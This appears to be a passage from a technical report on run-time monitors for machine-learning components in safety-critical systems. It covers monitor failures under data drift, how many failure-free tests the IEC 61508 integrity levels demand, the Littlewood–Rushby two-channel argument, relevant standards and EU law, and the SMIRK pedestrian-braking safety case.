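Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's errors, yet the check on image properties rejected hardly more images than before. This kind of blur evidently leaves brightness and the other three properties mostly within their usual ranges. In strong fog, the check rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on about 70% of the images.

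Under strong noise, the check on network internals rejected 6% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the right ones, so a rejected prediction was more likely to be right than an accepted one. On undamaged images, the same check was the best of the three monitors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied closely to a model is also sensitive to whatever disturbs the model, and they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first. This works for noise but not for medium blur, because the filter let most of the blurred images through.

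Thresholds can also become unsuitable when the data change. Li and colleagues chose two thresholds using one set of unfamiliar photographs, then applied them to a test in which the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. The system scored 26.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines the accuracy of accepted labels with the share of familiar images answered correctly. With the best thresholds for the new data, it would have scored 31.9. The best minimum for the top probability fell from 0.93 to 0.37, a change that a developer could hardly have predicted.

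Mathematical guarantees can also fail when data drift. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that the proof doesn't hold for samples from another distribution. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, lists guarantees under drift as a key open problem. A monitor that checks fixed operating conditions may also be unreliable if its estimate of the current situation comes from data that have drifted.

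Developers could add a separate drift detector, such as SafeML, which compares recent batches of data with the training data. They can measure its false-alarm rate, because they have plenty of data from normal conditions. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), they can't give its detection rate in absolute numbers, because they have no representative sample of everything that might lie outside those conditions. Simple boundaries are an exception. If a car's classifier is approved only for Germany, a GPS check can detect when the car crosses the border, and engineers can estimate how often GPS fails.

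Some changes are deliberate, and an attacker trying to fool a classifier may also target its monitor. For ordinary drift, developers usually collect new data and retrain the classifier. Retraining may restore its accuracy, but it also changes which errors remain, so the developers have to measure the wrapper's coverage again.

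## What evidence justifies relying on a wrapper?

Safety standards limit how often a function may fail dangerously. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as a boiler's emergency shutdown, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits the probability of failure each time it is needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, it limits the number of failures per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times as strict as the one below. A test on a public dataset cannot come close to confirming that a function meets the stricter levels.

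### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a wrapped sign reader delivers a wrong label with probability $p$, and its developers test it on $n$ independent signs without a single failure. As with the uncertainty wrappers, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the bound is

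$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a target of one failure in a million demands, the developers therefore need about three million signs and no failures. If they observe one failure, they need about 4.7 million. Applying the same rule to the limits in IEC 61508 gives:

| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Limit per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
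| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

A sign reader works continuously, so the hourly limits apply. If a car passes ten speed signs an hour and every misreading is dangerous, one failure in a million signs works out to one every 100,000 hours, which only just reaches SIL 1.

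A reader has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. One that fails on exactly one sign in a million has a 5% chance of reading three million signs without an error, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records three million images in 28 hours, but consecutive frames show the same sign, so they don't count as independent trials. At ten signs an hour, one car would need 34 years to pass three million signs, and a fleet of 100 cars would need about four months. The test also needs very accurate labels. If the people who label the signs get one in 10,000 wrong, about 300 of the three million labels will be wrong. The bound applies only to the version that the developers tested, in conditions like those of the test.

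Testing the wrapper separately doesn't reduce the number of signs needed. If the sign reader alone is wrong on 1% of signs, the wrapper must miss no more than one in 10,000 of those errors. To show this, the developers need to test the wrapper on 30,000 of the reader's own errors, and it has to catch them all. The reader has to process three million signs to make that many errors.

Public datasets are much smaller than this. A faultless result on 10,000 images supports an error-rate bound of 3 in 10,000 at best, and the wrapped classifiers in published experiments are rarely faultless. The decision tree wrapped in SPROUT, for example, still delivered wrong labels for 7.4% of network records.

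### Can binary classifiers meet the targets?

Most standards set limits for a function of the whole system, so engineers must decide how much of that limit to allot to each component. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, did this for an intrusion detector on a car's internal network, where an attacker could inject messages that operate the brakes. They assessed the detector as ASIL A, the lowest of the car industry's four safety classes, with an acceptable risk of 0.01.

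Such a detector gives each record a numerical score and uses it to label the record "normal" or "attack". Gharib and colleagues examined the scores of the missed attacks, then marked off a range of scores in which the car must not use the label "normal". They enlarged this range until the missed attacks outside it made up no more than 1% of all records. A label inside the range is in effect a rejection, and the car has to switch to some safe response.

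How a detector's missed attacks are spread across its scores can matter more than how many it misses. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the detector LOF missed attacks amounting to 6.6% of all records, but most of them had similar scores, so the car could still use over 90% of LOF's labels. On CICIDS18, the detector ODIN missed only 2.0%, but only 51% of its labels were usable because the misses were scattered across all the scores that count as "normal".

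Gharib and colleagues ran 12 detectors on nine datasets. In 43 of the 108 combinations, at least 90% of the labels were usable. They conclude that these detectors could be used in their example system.

This criterion is weaker than it looks. For an intrusion detector, a demand is an attack, so a limit of 0.01 per demand should mean missing at most one attack in 100. The study divides missed attacks by all records, including normal ones. If 5% of records are attacks, a detector can miss one attack in five and still meet the limit. If fewer than 1% are attacks, as on almost any real car, a detector that never raises an alarm also meets the limit. One detector labeled every record an attack and got a perfect score, because the criterion counts false alarms as safe. The algorithm also uses the same labeled records to choose the range and to compute the usable share, so results on new data could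 be worse.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes avoid testing on millions of demands if one of two components is simple enough to prove correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with a system in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is a complex program that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so extensively analysed that it may be "perfect".

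In his slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Failure here means violating a critical claim in the system's safety argument, so a perfect program may still have harmless bugs. A program is either perfect or not, but an assessor can be more or less confident that it is, and further verification can increase that confidence.

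Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is not perfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is not perfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying two failure rates is usually a mistake, because the same snow that makes a sign reader fail may also make its wrapper fail. Here, however, only $p_A$ is a failure rate. Whether B is perfect was settled when engineers wrote it and doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of A in the snow doesn't make B any less likely to be perfect.

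Suppose tests support a $p_A$ of 1 in 10,000 and an assessor is 99% sure that B is perfect. The bound is then one in a million. Testing A requires about 30,000 failure-free demands instead of three million, because the analysis of B supplies the remaining factor of 100.

The result is an average over the assessor's doubt about whether B is perfect, which matters to a manufacturer that installs the same program in every car. There is a 99% probability that B is perfect and the whole fleet is safe from this type of failure, and a 1% probability that B has a flaw and every car could fail as often as once in 10,000 demands.

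The assessor doesn't know the exact values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ either, and the uncertainties about them may be correlated. Suppose the project's requirements are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, $p_A$ is 0.001 and $p_B$ is 0.01, and if they are poor, $p_A$ is 0.003 and $p_B$ is 0.09. Multiplying the averages (0.002 and 0.05) gives 0.00010, but the average of the two products is 0.00014. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives more cautious bounds that don't require the assessor to estimate this correlation. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

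Needless interventions require a separate calculation. If B wrongly triggers the brakes, the car brakes even when A is working correctly, so $p_A$ doesn't reduce this risk. The designer must also show that B is unlikely to act without cause.

### Why a trained adjudicator doesn't qualify

The argument about a possibly perfect monitor has several conditions:

- Engineers can state exactly what B must do to prevent the harm.
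- B is simple enough for them to prove, or come close to proving, that it always does this.
- B's inputs are correct, or the estimate of $p_B$ includes the chance that they aren't.
- The system has a safe state, and B can bring it about in time whatever A does.

A monitor that compares a distance with a fixed limit can meet the first two conditions, and so can the rule that a driverless bus must not open its doors while moving.

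SPROUT's adjudicator, a random forest, fails the first condition. A perfect adjudicator would reject every dangerous misclassification, and nobody can specify which combinations of uncertainty measures accompany those misclassifications. Engineers could prove that the program computes the forest's votes correctly, but this wouldn't show that the votes are right.

The adjudicator is also known to miss errors. A monitor that has let through even one dangerous error it was supposed to stop is certainly not perfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$, the same as with no monitor. The adjudicator may still catch most errors, but the developers can claim credit for that only by testing it.

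A monitor that might be perfect has another advantage when developers retrain the component. A learned wrapper's coverage can change with every new version of the component, but a monitor that never misses a danger has full coverage for any component, so the developers only need to measure $p_A$ again.

Developers can claim a tested error rate for a learned wrapper and its classifier together. Suppose a wrapped sign reader delivers six wrong labels on 30,000 independent signs. The observed error rate is 2 in 10,000, and the 95% upper bound is about 4 in 10,000.

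The developers can then treat the wrapped classifier as channel A and add a simple monitor as channel B. If an assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the bound falls from 4 in 10,000 to 4 in a million. This works only for dangers that the monitor covers, such as collisions.

### What standards and law require of monitors

Current standards and laws encourage run-time monitoring, but the main ones don't set a minimum coverage for monitors. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so its guidance isn't binding. It describes systems that switch to a backup when they detect a problem, and supervision functions that keep an AI component's behaviour within safe limits. Engineers can often build these supervision functions with conventional technology and apply existing safety standards to them.

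Under ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), manufacturers need an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. Monitoring can be part of that evidence. The document supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in cars, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

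ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for aircraft, is closer to the argument of Littlewood and Rushby. Its 2021 edition describes an arrangement like Simplex, with a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to the level of assurance that the danger requires, but the complex function doesn't have to reach that level.

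The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its machine-learning guidance, published in 2024, advises applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for and whether outputs stay within expected performance limits. The system should alert users to deviations. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards building this guidance into its rules.

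Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article therefore permits a fail-safe plan but doesn't require one, and it doesn't specify how reliable the plan must be.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which fall under their own EU legislation, but the European Commission must take the article's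 requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

### A safety case that relies on a monitor

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

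SMIRK works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks whether the detection is plausible. For example, pedestrians don't fly.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

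The two checks are the wrapper, which the researchers call a safety cage. When it rejects a detection, the car doesn't brake.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake in time. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can be fatal, and the driver can hardly prevent it. The safety case therefore makes two main claims about the component. The first, that it identifies pedestrians, depends mainly on the neural network. The second, that it rejects false detections that don't resemble the training data, depends on the wrapper.

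The evidence comes from simulated images that the developers had not used, and engineers from a different company led the tests.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK needs the autoencoder to stay within its limit for false detections. Adding it makes the component miss almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians, though this figure is also within its limit. The autoencoder removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, so only 10% of the detections it removed were false.

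In the detailed results, all 2,762 detections lost to the autoencoder were within 50 metres, and 2,546 were of a single simulated figure, a male construction worker. The development data contained three figures in casual or business clothes and no construction worker, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because he differed from the figures in that data. Each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images within 50 metres, so the miss rate for the construction worker was about 8%. This is above the 7% limit, although the average over all figures was below it. The safety case sets no separate limit for each type of pedestrian.

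SMIRK is also designed to treat an object it has rejected once as an anomaly in all later images, so a single wrong rejection could prevent it from braking for a real pedestrian. Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres because it couldn't reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at that range.

The evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking comes from tests with simple shapes. In the verification images, the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid within 80 metres, but the images of these shapes came from only 40 simulated runs. If each run is treated as an independent trial, 40 successes give a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate. In a separate test of the complete system, SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 scenarios or 13 slightly altered versions of them, which gives a bound of about 11%. Neither set of runs is a random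 sample of what a car would meet on a road.

SMIRK braked in all 25 of the main pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away.

The rule that pedestrians don't fly might be simple enough to be called perfect, but the autoencoder isn't, so the claim about false detections depends on the tests. Those tests cover clear daytime weather on a country road, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even crude simulations can be informative. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulator reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. But those researchers already knew which bugs to look for, while SMIRK's simulator contains only the objects its developers put there. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.
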